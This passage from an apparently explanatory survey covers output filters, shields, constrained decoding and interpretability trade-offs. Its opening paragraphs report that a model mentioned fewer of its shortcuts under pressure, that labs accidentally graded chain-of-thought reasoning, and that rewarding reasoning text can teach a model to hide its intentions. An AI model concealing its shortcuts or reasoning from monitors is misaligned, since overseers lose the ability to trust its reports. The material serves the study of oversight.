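The wording also changed more than the disclosure did. The share of its shortcuts that the model mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6% by the end, a relative fall of 28%, compared with 61% for the words. The model may have described many of the shortcuts it still mentioned more briefly or in different terms.

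The other ways of rewarding readability act more directly on the computation than a reward on written reasoning does. A limit on connections, as in OpenAI's sparse models, restricts what the network can calculate with, so the network can't satisfy it by changing its wording. A concept bottleneck falls in between, because the answer depends on the concept scores, but those scores can leak information beyond the concepts they are meant to represent. Written reasoning also affects the answer, but a model can calculate things it never writes down, and rewarding readable text doesn't make those calculations readable.

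Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such a policy is easy to break by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally graded written reasoning during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and its earlier *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

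Kirchner and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that rewarding the chain of thought could encourage a model to hide its intentions. This gave them a second reason to suggest a separate translator. The designer can reward the translation for being readable without rewarding the original reasoning. Someone who wants to know how the model reached its answer then has to read the original, however hard it is to follow.

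## Checking a learned driver's decisions against rules

An output filter checks only a network's proposed actions, so it doesn't depend on whether the network reasons in words or numbers. This approach suits self-driving cars because many of the rules already exist, as traffic laws or physical limits on how sharply a car can turn and brake.

Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *SafetyNet*, describe such a filter from Woven Planet, a Toyota company. Their planner, a neural network, learned from 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. It receives the positions of nearby road users, a map, the traffic lights and the route. From these it proposes a trajectory, which lists where the car should be and how it should be moving at each of the next few moments. A second component, which engineers wrote by hand, then makes three kinds of check:

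- Physical feasibility: the trajectory must stay within limits on acceleration, turning and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes).
- Legality: it must not run a red light or a stop sign, violate another driver's right of way, or leave the road.
- Collisions: it must not overlap the predicted positions of other road users or leave too small a gap.

If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise, the rule-based layer generates simple lane-following alternatives that hold a speed, keep a distance from the vehicle ahead, or make an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on these and chooses the acceptable one closest to the planner's proposal.

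### One proposal, from rejection to replacement

Suppose the car is travelling at 8 metres per second (about 18 miles per hour) and the back of a turning bus still blocks the lane 20 metres ahead. The planner treats the bus as if it were as short as a car and proposes to continue at the same speed.

Driving straight at a constant speed is physically easy, so the proposal passes the first check. The light is green and the car would stay on the road, so it passes the second. It fails the third, because after three seconds the car would overlap the bus. With invented figures, and counting only distance along the lane, the options look like this:

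| Trajectory | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Checks | Distance from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposal | 8 m | 16 m | 24 m | Hits the bus | – |
| Hold speed | 8 m | 16 m | 24 m | Hits the bus | 0 |
| Keep a distance | 7 m | 12 m | 15 m | Passes | 9.9 |
| Emergency stop | 4 m | 4 m | 4 m | Passes | 23.7 |

The last column is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For keeping a distance, it is √(1² + 4² + 9²), or 9.9. The car therefore slows down behind the bus instead of braking hard.

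### Fewer collisions, slower driving

Vitelli and colleagues tested the system in simulation on 80 hours of recorded driving that they had kept out of training. The simulated vehicles around the car could brake to avoid it. These are the numbers of events per 1,000 miles:

| | Planner alone | With the rule-based layer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
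| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Driving too slowly | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

The layer made the ride safer and more comfortable, but the car made less progress. The car was considered to be driving too slowly if it was behind the human driver's recorded position and travelling at least 5 metres per second slower.

A rate of 4.6 per 1,000 miles is still one collision every 217 miles, although the count includes coming within five centimetres of an obstacle. The layer kept collisions close to zero even with planners trained on much less data, so much of the safety probably comes from the rules. Vitelli and colleagues didn't test the rule-based trajectories without a learned planner, so it's unclear how much the planner adds.

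Vitelli and colleagues then tested the system over more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco, with human safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and steered around parked vehicles, which shows that the system can handle real streets. The rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate, 150 miles would produce only 0.7 collisions on average, so the test was far too short to confirm that rate. The researchers don't report how often the safety drivers had to take over.

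### Shields: blocking moves that lead to trouble later

In one simulated failure, an acceptable trajectory had brought the car close to the centre line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. The layer could no longer find a trajectory that kept a comfortable distance. A filter that looks further ahead could have kept the car out of that position.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call this kind of filter a shield. They designed it for systems that learn by trial and error. A computer works out the shield in advance from a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. The specification uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".

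The calculation treats safety as a game against an environment that may always make the worst possible move. It finds W, the set of states from which the system can keep to the specification forever, whatever the environment does. In each state, the shield then allows

allowed actions = {a : every state that could follow a is in W}

It blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the model, a property that Alshiekh and colleagues call minimum interference.

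The example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

If the valve opens at 93 litres, the tank gains at most 6 litres in three seconds, so it can't rise above 99. If it opens at 94, the tank could reach 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow opening it at 97, since the level could rise only to 99. The tank could then overflow a second later because the valve would still be locked open. The shield also prevents the valve from closing below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve can reopen.

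A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the learner has chosen it. Alshiekh and colleagues tried shields on four kinds of simulated task:

- A car learning to drive around a block still crashed at the end of training without a shield. With one, it never crashed and it learned faster.
- In the water tank, learners with and without a shield both found the best strategy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner.
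- In *Seaquest*, an Atari game about a submarine, the shield enforced two rules about when to surface and didn't change the learner's performance.
- In a grid world with a moving opponent, a shielded learner found the best route only when it could submit three ranked choices and received no penalty for rejected ones. With other settings, it settled on a worse route.

Shields can speed up learning because, when a shield replaces an action, the learner can update its estimates for both the rejected action and the replacement. But the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

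The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for this model the method's main downside, but consider it unavoidable when safety depends on the state of the environment. The tank is easy to model. Its game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. Traffic is much harder to model, because if the model lets an oncoming car swerve across the line at any moment, there may be no safe way to use a two-way road, and if it rules that out, the guarantee no longer holds when a driver does swerve.

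### When the rules receive the wrong facts

SafetyNet and shields also need correct information about the car's surroundings. For example, a rule against running red lights doesn't help if the vision system classifies a red light as green.

In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) measured how often such reports contradict basic facts about the road. They used 22 driving videos, each about eight minutes long. Each road user or traffic light in the videos has a box around it with some of 41 labels, such as "car", "brake" and "left pavement". They wrote 243 requirements that all the correct labels satisfy. Most forbid two labels from occurring together, such as red and green for the same light. Another requires anything crossing the road to be a pedestrian or a cyclist. The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the requirements rule out all but about five million.

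Six video networks trained only on labelled examples broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes classified a traffic light as both red and green.

That percentage may make the networks' errors look more serious than they were. One requirement is that every box must contain a road user or a traffic light, and another is that it must have a location unless it contains a traffic light. A prediction with no labels therefore breaks two requirements, about as many as the typical prediction broke. The share of faulty predictions also rose to 99% when the confidence threshold for reporting a label was highest. Many of the violations probably came from missing labels, which are less alarming than contradictory ones.

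Giunchiglia and colleagues then added a filter that replaced each faulty prediction with an acceptable one. Their first version changed as few labels as possible. It lowered accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by up to 0.4 points. The unfiltered networks scored between 12.7 and 30.8 out of 100.

Counting changes ignores which label is more likely to be wrong. Suppose a network gives a light a score of 0.9 for red and 0.6 for green, and reports every label above 0.5. Removing either label takes one change, so the first filter has no reason to prefer one over the other. A better version gives each change a cost:

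cost of changing a label = network's usual accuracy on that label × its confidence in this case

If the network is equally accurate on both colours, removing green carries a smaller penalty, so the filter keeps red. This version never lowered accuracy, and raised it by at most 0.18 points. Giunchiglia and colleagues report the best of nine confidence cut-offs for each network, which could account for gains this small. The corrections took at most about a thousandth of a second, so enforcing the requirements added almost no delay here.

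Adding the requirements to the training loss raised accuracy by up to 1.4 points but didn't significantly reduce the number of faulty predictions. Only the filter guaranteed that every prediction met the requirements.

Even then, a prediction can satisfy all 243 requirements and still be false. If a network mistakes a red light for a green one, a rule about stopping at red lights won't make the car stop.

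### Testing a whole model before release

Beaudouin and colleagues use a different method as their example of an output filter, the "Seldonian" algorithms that Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019). The name comes from a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. These algorithms test a whole model before anyone uses it, whereas SafetyNet and shields check each decision.

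The user defines a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, so that any value above zero is unacceptable, and chooses the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ. The algorithm then has to satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the learning algorithm, and a(D) is the model it produces from those data. The probability is over the datasets the algorithm might receive, so with δ at 0.05, it would release an unacceptable model for at most 5% of them.

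The algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses the first to choose a candidate model and the second to estimate how badly that model might behave. If the estimate doesn't give enough confidence that the model is acceptable, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Thomas and colleagues tried this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions had to keep the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability.

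Suppose a candidate model's errors differ by 0.03 in the test data, with a margin of error of 0.03. The true difference could be as large as 0.06, so the algorithm returns no model. With four times as much test data, the margin would shrink to about 0.015. If the measured difference stayed the same, the true difference would probably be at most 0.045, and the algorithm could return the model.

One drawback is therefore that a user with little data may get no model at all. In a related task, predicting whether a student's grades would average above 3.0, the Seldonian algorithms returned models when given a reasonable amount of data, and lost little accuracy.

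A second experiment used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary learning algorithm often recommended insulin rules that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it safely improved the treatment with one to five months of data.

This guarantee is weaker than a shield's because it covers only average behaviour on cases like those in the data. An approved model can still make a terrible prediction for one student, and nothing checks that prediction after release. But the guarantee is easier to obtain than a shield's because the method doesn't need a model of how the environment responds to every action.

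### What a rejection explains

As with the debt limit in the loan example, a failed check fully explains why SafetyNet rejected a trajectory, but not why the planner proposed it. "The trajectory overlaps a bus" doesn't explain why a network trained on careful human driving would steer into one. Vitelli and colleagues had to examine failures by hand, and they concluded that the network gave too little weight to the size of large vehicles. They also traced some failures to yield at intersections to artificial disturbances they had added to the car's position during training. The filter helped them find the failures, but these explanations are post hoc.

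People can also learn from rules, in advance, what a system will never do. A regulator can understand "the car will not enter a junction on red" without knowing anything about the planner. The reliability of that rule depends on the vision system and, if a shield enforces it, on the model of the environment.

The filter provides the least explanation when the car follows the planner's trajectory, as it did about 92% of the time in San Francisco. If a passenger asks why the car changed lanes, the filter can show only that the move was feasible, legal and unlikely to cause a collision. Staying in the lane might have passed the same checks. Even when the filter substitutes its own trajectory, the rules don't fully explain the choice, because the filter picks the candidate closest to the planner's proposal.

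### Rule checks beside end-to-end models

Some companies now use end-to-end driving models, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data directly into driving decisions. Such a model doesn't have to label pedestrians or traffic lights along the way, which makes it harder to apply rules about them.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that passes unlabelled numbers between its parts but also produces a readable description of objects and the road layout. This description helps a separate onboard system, which acts as an output filter, check the model's proposed trajectories.

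Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the checking layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met Waymo's safety bar (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as pursuing end-to-end systems, and notes that the standards Waymo promotes favour its own head start.

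Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. That result is for the whole system. Waymo's two posts don't give crash rates with and without the checking layer, a comparison that Vitelli and colleagues made in simulation.

Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based". It uses techniques such as reinforcement learning to enforce physical limits and traffic laws. If a learned component decides whether a trajectory breaks a rule, the reason for a rejection could be as hard to trace as the reason for the proposal. SafetyNet avoids this problem because its checks are handwritten.

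NVIDIA's driver-assistance system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional safety system. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief shows safety checks that send the car either the model's validated plan or a fallback plan from the conventional system.

TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the car switches to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" when it isn't very confident. Low confidence can trigger the fallback in unfamiliar situations that no rule covers. But it explains less than a broken rule does, because the driver learns that the system was unsure but not what was wrong with the plan.

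## Restricting language systems to permitted outputs

SafetyNet lets a network propose any trajectory and then checks it. A designer can restrict a language system's output more tightly, either by preparing a list of permitted outputs or by ruling out words as the system generates text.

Google's Smart Reply suggests short answers to emails. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version, which ran in the company's Inbox app. A neural network reads the incoming message and gives a probability to any possible reply, one word at a time. It learned from real emails, so without a limit it could suggest "your the best!", "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". The researchers therefore made the network choose from a prepared set of replies. Banning particular words would not have been enough, because people can phrase an offensive message in too many ways.

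### How Google built the list

They started with the few million most frequent sentences in users' anonymised emails. A program removed inessential words, so that "Thanks for your kind update" and "Thanks for the status update" counted as versions of the same reply.

The researchers then grouped the replies by intent. They defined about 100 groups by hand, such as "thanks" and "sounds good", and gave each three to five examples. An algorithm then spread these labels to other sentences that shared short phrases with the examples. To find intents the researchers had missed, it picked 100 unlabelled sentences at random, treated each as a possible new group, and spread the labels again. It repeated this until no new groups appeared.

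Finally, human raters judged whether the highest-scoring sentences in each group belonged there. This checked a sentence's meaning but not its suitability as a reply, so a rater could correctly place "Thanks hon!" in the "thanks" group even though it would be a bad suggestion for most emails.

### Keeping the search inside the list

Google processed hundreds of millions of messages a day, so scoring every reply on the list for each message would have taken too long. Kannan and colleagues arranged the list as a trie, a tree in which replies that begin with the same words share a branch. Suppose the list contains only "I can do Tuesday", "I can be there" and "Sorry, I can't". After "I can", the tree has branches only for "do" and "be", so the search never builds "I can bring a cake", even if the network gives it a high probability.

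The search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial replies, extends each by one word, drops any that leave the tree, and again keeps the most probable. In 93% of cases, keeping 16 partial replies led to the same best reply as scoring the whole list. Keeping 128 raised this to 99%. The work depends on the number of partial replies and their length, not on the size of the list.

The intent labels also let the designers control the mix of suggestions. The network strongly favoured positive replies, so when the top results included a "yes" but no "no", the system searched again among only the negative replies. For "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the third suggestion became "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." When the researchers switched off the rules for varying the suggestions, clicks fell by about 7.5%.

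### What the list left out

Smart Reply offered suggestions for about 11% of messages and helped with 10% of all replies that Inbox users sent from mobile devices. A separate network that needed less computation decided which messages should get suggestions. Most of the messages it screened out were probably newsletters and automatic updates, which don't need an answer. It also screened out open-ended questions and sensitive topics, where a short stock reply would be inappropriate.

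The list excluded much of what people write. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so a list of frequent sentences can't include them. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that only "a small fraction" of the messages in their data had a real reply on the list.

Their main accuracy test didn't measure this problem, because it used only messages whose real reply was on the list. The network ranked that reply among its top ten 48.3% of the time, compared with 32.1% for a ranking by popularity. The researchers didn't compare the list with freely written suggestions, so their results don't show how many useful replies the list excluded. Google evidently considered the restriction worthwhile, since the later version in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) still chose from a fixed set.

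### An approved list for prescriptions

The same approach is now used in medicine, where a bad output could do more harm than it would in an email. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah has approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne.

In a Utah pilot of AI acne prescriptions, patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system can select only from preapproved treatments and can't compose its own prescription, according to company statements in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). All the treatments are topical (applied to the skin), and the pilot excludes severe acne and patients under 18. Nolla's clinicians handle non-topical drugs, the company's chief medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe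 acne treatments*.

The list rules out a dangerous drug, but it can't prevent the system from choosing the wrong cream or treating a rash that isn't acne. Physicians are supposed to catch those errors, in three stages that ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) takes from the company's blog:

- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
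- For up to 500 patients after that, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- In the last stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a clinician.

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a slightly different schedule, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

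To move to the next stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians, cause no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. Nolla says that clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, which means they may still disagree with up to one in 25. The safety target is also easier to meet than it sounds, because 100 patients could have no serious adverse events even if the true rate were as high as about 3%.

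The state has added a legal limit to the technical one. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may use its exemption only for the services in its proposal, and its terms of use can't exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs. A patient can therefore find out which kinds of treatment were possible and who is responsible for a mistake. Like other filters, though, the list doesn't explain why the system chose one treatment over another.

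### Blocking tokens while a model writes

For longer outputs, such as computer programs or completed forms, designers write a grammar, a set of rules that defines which sequences of tokens are valid. They use rules because there are too many valid outputs to list. One common use is to make a language model produce JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read.

The simplest way to enforce a grammar is rejection sampling, in which the model writes freely and a program discards any output that breaks the rules. This can waste a lot of computing, so most systems use constrained decoding. Before the model picks each token, a program removes every token that can't lead to a permitted output and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1:

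q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Σᵤ p(u | s), if t is allowed

q(t | s) = 0, otherwise

Here s is the text so far, t is a possible next token, and p is the model's own probability. The sum runs over every allowed token u.

Suppose a bank's assistant must fill in a field called "approved" with either "true" or "false". The model gives "true" a probability of 0.3 and "false" 0.2, and the other 0.5 goes to tokens that would begin a sentence, such as "The". Constrained decoding removes those tokens and divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5, which gives "true" 0.6 and "false" 0.4. The field will always be valid, even if the model would probably have written "The application is missing a page."

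### How the filter changes the choice

Rescaling looks harmless because it keeps the ratio between "true" and "false". Over several tokens, however, it can reverse which output is most likely.

Suppose an output starts with either A or B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. If the model continues freely, it reaches a valid ending only 1% of the time after A, but 90% of the time after B. In 1,000 free attempts, the results would be:

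| First token | Attempts | Valid outputs | Share of valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 9 | 9% |
| B | 100 | 90 | 91% |

Rejection sampling keeps these proportions, so 91% of its outputs start with B. Constrained decoding picks A 90% of the time, because at least one valid output starts with A and the filter therefore doesn't remove it at the first token. After A, the filter blocks all the likely endings, and the model has to produce one that had a 1% chance.

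Every output is still valid, but it is usually not the model's most probable valid answer. In the bank's case, the output could be a correctly formatted decision that the model would rarely have reached on its own.

Smart Reply's search is less prone to this problem because it keeps several partial replies and compares them using the network's original probabilities. A search that kept only one partial reply would choose A, but Smart Reply's search could keep both A and B, then find that a valid reply starting with B has a total probability of 0.09, compared with 0.009 for one starting with A.

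### Restoring the model's own proportions

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. Their method weights each token by its chance of leading to a valid output, which they call expected future grammaticality. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) defines this as the probability that the model will finish with a valid output if it continues freely from that point. With c for this probability, the corrected choice is

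q(t | s) = p(t | s) × c(s, t) / Σᵤ p(u | s) × c(s, u)

The product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B. Dividing each by their sum, 0.099, gives 9% for A and 91% for B, the same proportions as rejection sampling.

Finding c is hard, since computing it exactly would require following every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, starts by assuming that every continuation is valid. As *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains, whenever the model produces an invalid output, the algorithm records it, subtracts its probability and tries again.

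Suppose A has three invalid endings, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09, and B has one, with a probability of 0.1. If the algorithm happens to find them in this order, the chance of starting with A changes as follows:

| Invalid outputs found so far | Probability left for A | Probability left for B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| A's first | 0.36 | 0.1 | 78% |
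| A's first two | 0.09 | 0.1 | 47% |
| All three of A's | 0.009 | 0.1 | 8% |
| All four | 0.009 | 0.09 | 9% |

Four corrections are enough here, but a long text can go wrong in far more ways. Two choices at each of 20 positions give about a million possible sequences. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* points out that when errors are common, the number of errors ASAp has to discover grows exponentially with length, and the method becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

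Learning the correction beforehand takes less computation. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes training a small correction on 1,000 freely written outputs for each grammar. The correction uses the state of the parser, the program that tracks how far the text has got through the grammar. This state leaves out details that don't affect the grammar, so the correction is only approximate. The state can also lag behind the text, because the parser updates it only when a word is complete. In one example, the letters so far could only become `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`, but the parser's state was the same as before the word began.

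### Does a strict format make answers worse?

A format can lower accuracy for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The required symbols and labels may force the model to write text it would otherwise be unlikely to produce, as in the example with A and B. Or the format may permit only a final answer, so the model can't write out the steps that help it reach one.

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) started much of the argument by comparing three levels of restriction. The strictest was a "JSON mode" that enforces the format. The second only requested the format in the prompt. In the third, the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer in a separate step. The paper concluded that strict formats may hurt performance on tasks that require a lot of reasoning.

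Their results for the third method suggest that the required format itself isn't a problem. For most models, answers written freely and then converted were nearly as accurate as unrestricted ones. LLaMA 3 8B did slightly worse because it sometimes made mistakes in the conversion. Strict formats could also help when the task was to pick from fixed options. On DDXPlus, a test of medical diagnosis, JSON mode made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash considerably more accurate. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers reduced errors in selecting one.

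They found the reason for one of their worst results for JSON mode. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. The model had to commit to an answer before writing any reasoning, so the result shows the effect of answering immediately rather than the effect of JSON.

Kurt (2024), in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison had also used different prompts for free and structured answers. He reran three of the reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3 8B with closely matched prompts and a structure that left room for reasoning. The structured answers were slightly more accurate on all three. Kurt wrote this for .txt, which makes constrained-decoding software and so had an interest in the result.

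*Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the JSONSchemaBench benchmark, supports the same conclusion. On similar tasks, constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to about four percentage points when the output included a field for reasoning before the answer. Coverage was a practical limitation, however. Across about 10,000 real descriptions of JSON formats, the best tool could handle twice as many as the worst.

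A grammar that permits only the final answer does reduce accuracy. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that this happens because, without intermediate steps, the model has to finish the whole calculation within its fixed number of layers. The paper's method lets the model write freely and applies the grammar only between two markers around the formal parts. On tests of symbolic maths and logic, it was up to 10 points more accurate than both fully constrained and unconstrained writing. The gain over unconstrained writing suggests that the grammar itself helped once the model had room to reason, by preventing mistakes in the final expression.

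Training can reduce the losses further. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to adapt a model with one billion settings to writing under a grammar. The comparison methods leave the model as it is and correct its output during use, by generating ten candidates and then choosing among them or reweighting them. These are the scores on a task called Gloss:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
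| Most probable token at each step, no extra training | 0.339 |
| Ten candidates, reweighted after every token | 0.236 |
| Trained with GrammarRL | 0.554–0.559 |

The trained model writes only one answer, so it generates about a tenth as much text as the sampling methods. It also had the best score on CoNLL, a second task. Some of the low score without training therefore came from the model's poor fit to the grammar rather than a lack of good answers that the grammar permits. The training may also have improved the model at the task itself, which would make this effect look larger than it is. The model is very small by current standards, so these results don't show how much accuracy the strongest systems lose when held to a strict format.

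Designers should therefore put the reasoning before the answer and apply the strict grammar only to the answer, although generating the extra text takes more computing.

### Filters that report the broken rule

A grammar can ensure that a loan decision has a field for the applicant's debt, but not that the decision complies with the bank's debt limit. Amazon Web Services sells a filter called Automated Reasoning checks for rules like the debt limit.

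The customer supplies a policy document, and a language model turns it into formal rules that the customer can inspect and correct. When an assistant answers a question, a language model translates the answer into the same formal terms. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, then checks the translation against the rules.

Suppose the policy is that a bank may approve a loan only if repayments take no more than 40% of the applicant's income:

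approved → repayments ≤ 40

The assistant writes, "You qualify, although your repayments would take 45% of your income." The translation is "approved = true, repayments = 45". The rule doesn't allow both, so the solver marks the answer as invalid and returns the rule it contradicts. If the figure were 35%, the answer would be consistent with the rule but not proved correct, because the bank may have other conditions. The solver reports this as a separate result.

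This gives the user more than a plain refusal. A loan officer can read the rule, compare it with the policy and see which fact caused the conflict. The assistant can also use the rule to write a corrected answer.

The logic is exact, so the main risk is a mistake in one of the two translations. If the model that translates the answer writes 35 where the assistant wrote 45, the solver will reach a correct conclusion about the wrong statement. A mistake in translating the policy into rules is worse because it affects every answer that depends on the faulty rule.

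Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy", a best-case figure rather than an average, when it released the checks in August 2025. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report soundness above 99%, which they describe as a near-zero rate of false positives (invalid answers that the system declares valid). They achieve this partly by translating each answer several times and checking that the translations agree. This catches random errors but not a misreading that every translation shares.

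Both figures come from the vendor. Soundness counts only wrongly approved answers, so a checker could score well by approving very few. To judge how useful the filter would be, a bank also needs to measure how many correct answers the filter fails to approve, preferably on the bank's own policies and its customers' questions.

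## What interpretability costs across many models

The measured downsides of interpretability so far range from nothing detectable, for the tissue maps in the eye-scan system, to at least a hundredfold increase in computing, for OpenAI's sparse models. Individual examples could support almost any general view of these downsides, so theory and broader comparisons give a better idea of what to expect.

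### Two views of the trade-off

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for structured data, and criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises, but its axes have no units and it isn't based on data.

One of Rudin's counterexamples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict rearrest from more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules produces false positives and false negatives about as often as COMPAS does. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Matching COMPAS is weak evidence, though, because experts designed it by hand instead of training it to be as accurate as possible. Better evidence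 for her view comes from studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

The opposing view is that a restriction removes options, so it must reduce performance. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes a frequent trade-off between performance and explainability, particularly in neural networks. According to Beaudouin and colleagues, the trade-off arises because a system that must be explainable may reject a good solution that people can't reduce to factors they understand.

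Both sides can be right, because removing options never improves the best model available, but it can improve the model that training actually finds.

### Why a restriction can raise or lower accuracy

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, work this out without defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has marked some of the candidate models as readable, without looking at the training data, and that training picks the candidate with the fewest errors on past cases. That model's error rate on new cases has two parts:

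error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the error rate of the best candidate model. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model because the data are limited. Allowing only readable models can't reduce the approximation error, since the unrestricted set already includes them. It can reduce the estimation error, because a smaller set is less likely to include a bad model that fits the past cases by luck.

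A standard bound shows how much the number of candidates can matter. For a single model, the chance that the error rate on n past cases differs from the true error rate by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). With |H| candidates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting that total equal to a small probability d and solving for t gives

t = √((ln|H| + ln(2/d)) / 2n)

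With 10,000 past cases and d at 0.05, t is 0.187 for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates and 0.044 for 2⁵⁰.

The model that training picks may look better than it is by up to t, and the best candidate may look worse than it is by up to t. The chosen model's error rate is therefore at most 2t above the best candidate's. Suppose the best of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates has an error rate of 10%, and the best of the 2⁵⁰ readable ones has 13%. With 95% probability, the chosen model's error rate is no higher than this:

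| Past cases | All candidates | Readable candidates only |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 47.3% | 21.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 100,000,000 | 10.4% | 13.1% |

The restriction gives a much better guarantee when data is scarce, but with enough data the guarantee is weaker by nearly the three points that separate the two best models. These are worst-case limits, and large networks usually do far better than such limits suggest, so the table shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The direction matches the experiments with KBANN and other methods of injecting rules, in which the rules helped most when examples were scarce.

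Requiring a model to be readable can also make a good one harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a formula with three alternatives, each a list of conditions that must all be true. Researchers have shown that no efficient method can find such a formula in general, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. The task becomes feasible if the formula can take a different form. For instance, "(A and B) or C or D" is equivalent to "(A or C or D) and (B or C or D)", and any formula with three alternatives can be rewritten this way as a list of three-part conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features, a learner has 64,000 such conditions to choose from. The long version makes the same predictions and takes far less computing to find, but learning it requires more examples and few people could read it.

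### The argument from many equally good models

The statistical account allows for a large loss if every readable candidate is poor. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give a reason to expect a good one. They study the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. It contains every model that does almost as well as the best one on the training data:

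training loss of the model ≤ lowest training loss + θ

Here θ is the performance loss the user will tolerate. The larger this set is, the more likely it seems to contain at least one readable member.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 candidate models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best. If the readable models were a random sample of the candidates, 526 of them would give a 99% chance that the best readable model is about as good as the best candidate overall. If only 0.1% of the candidates were good, it would take 5,156.

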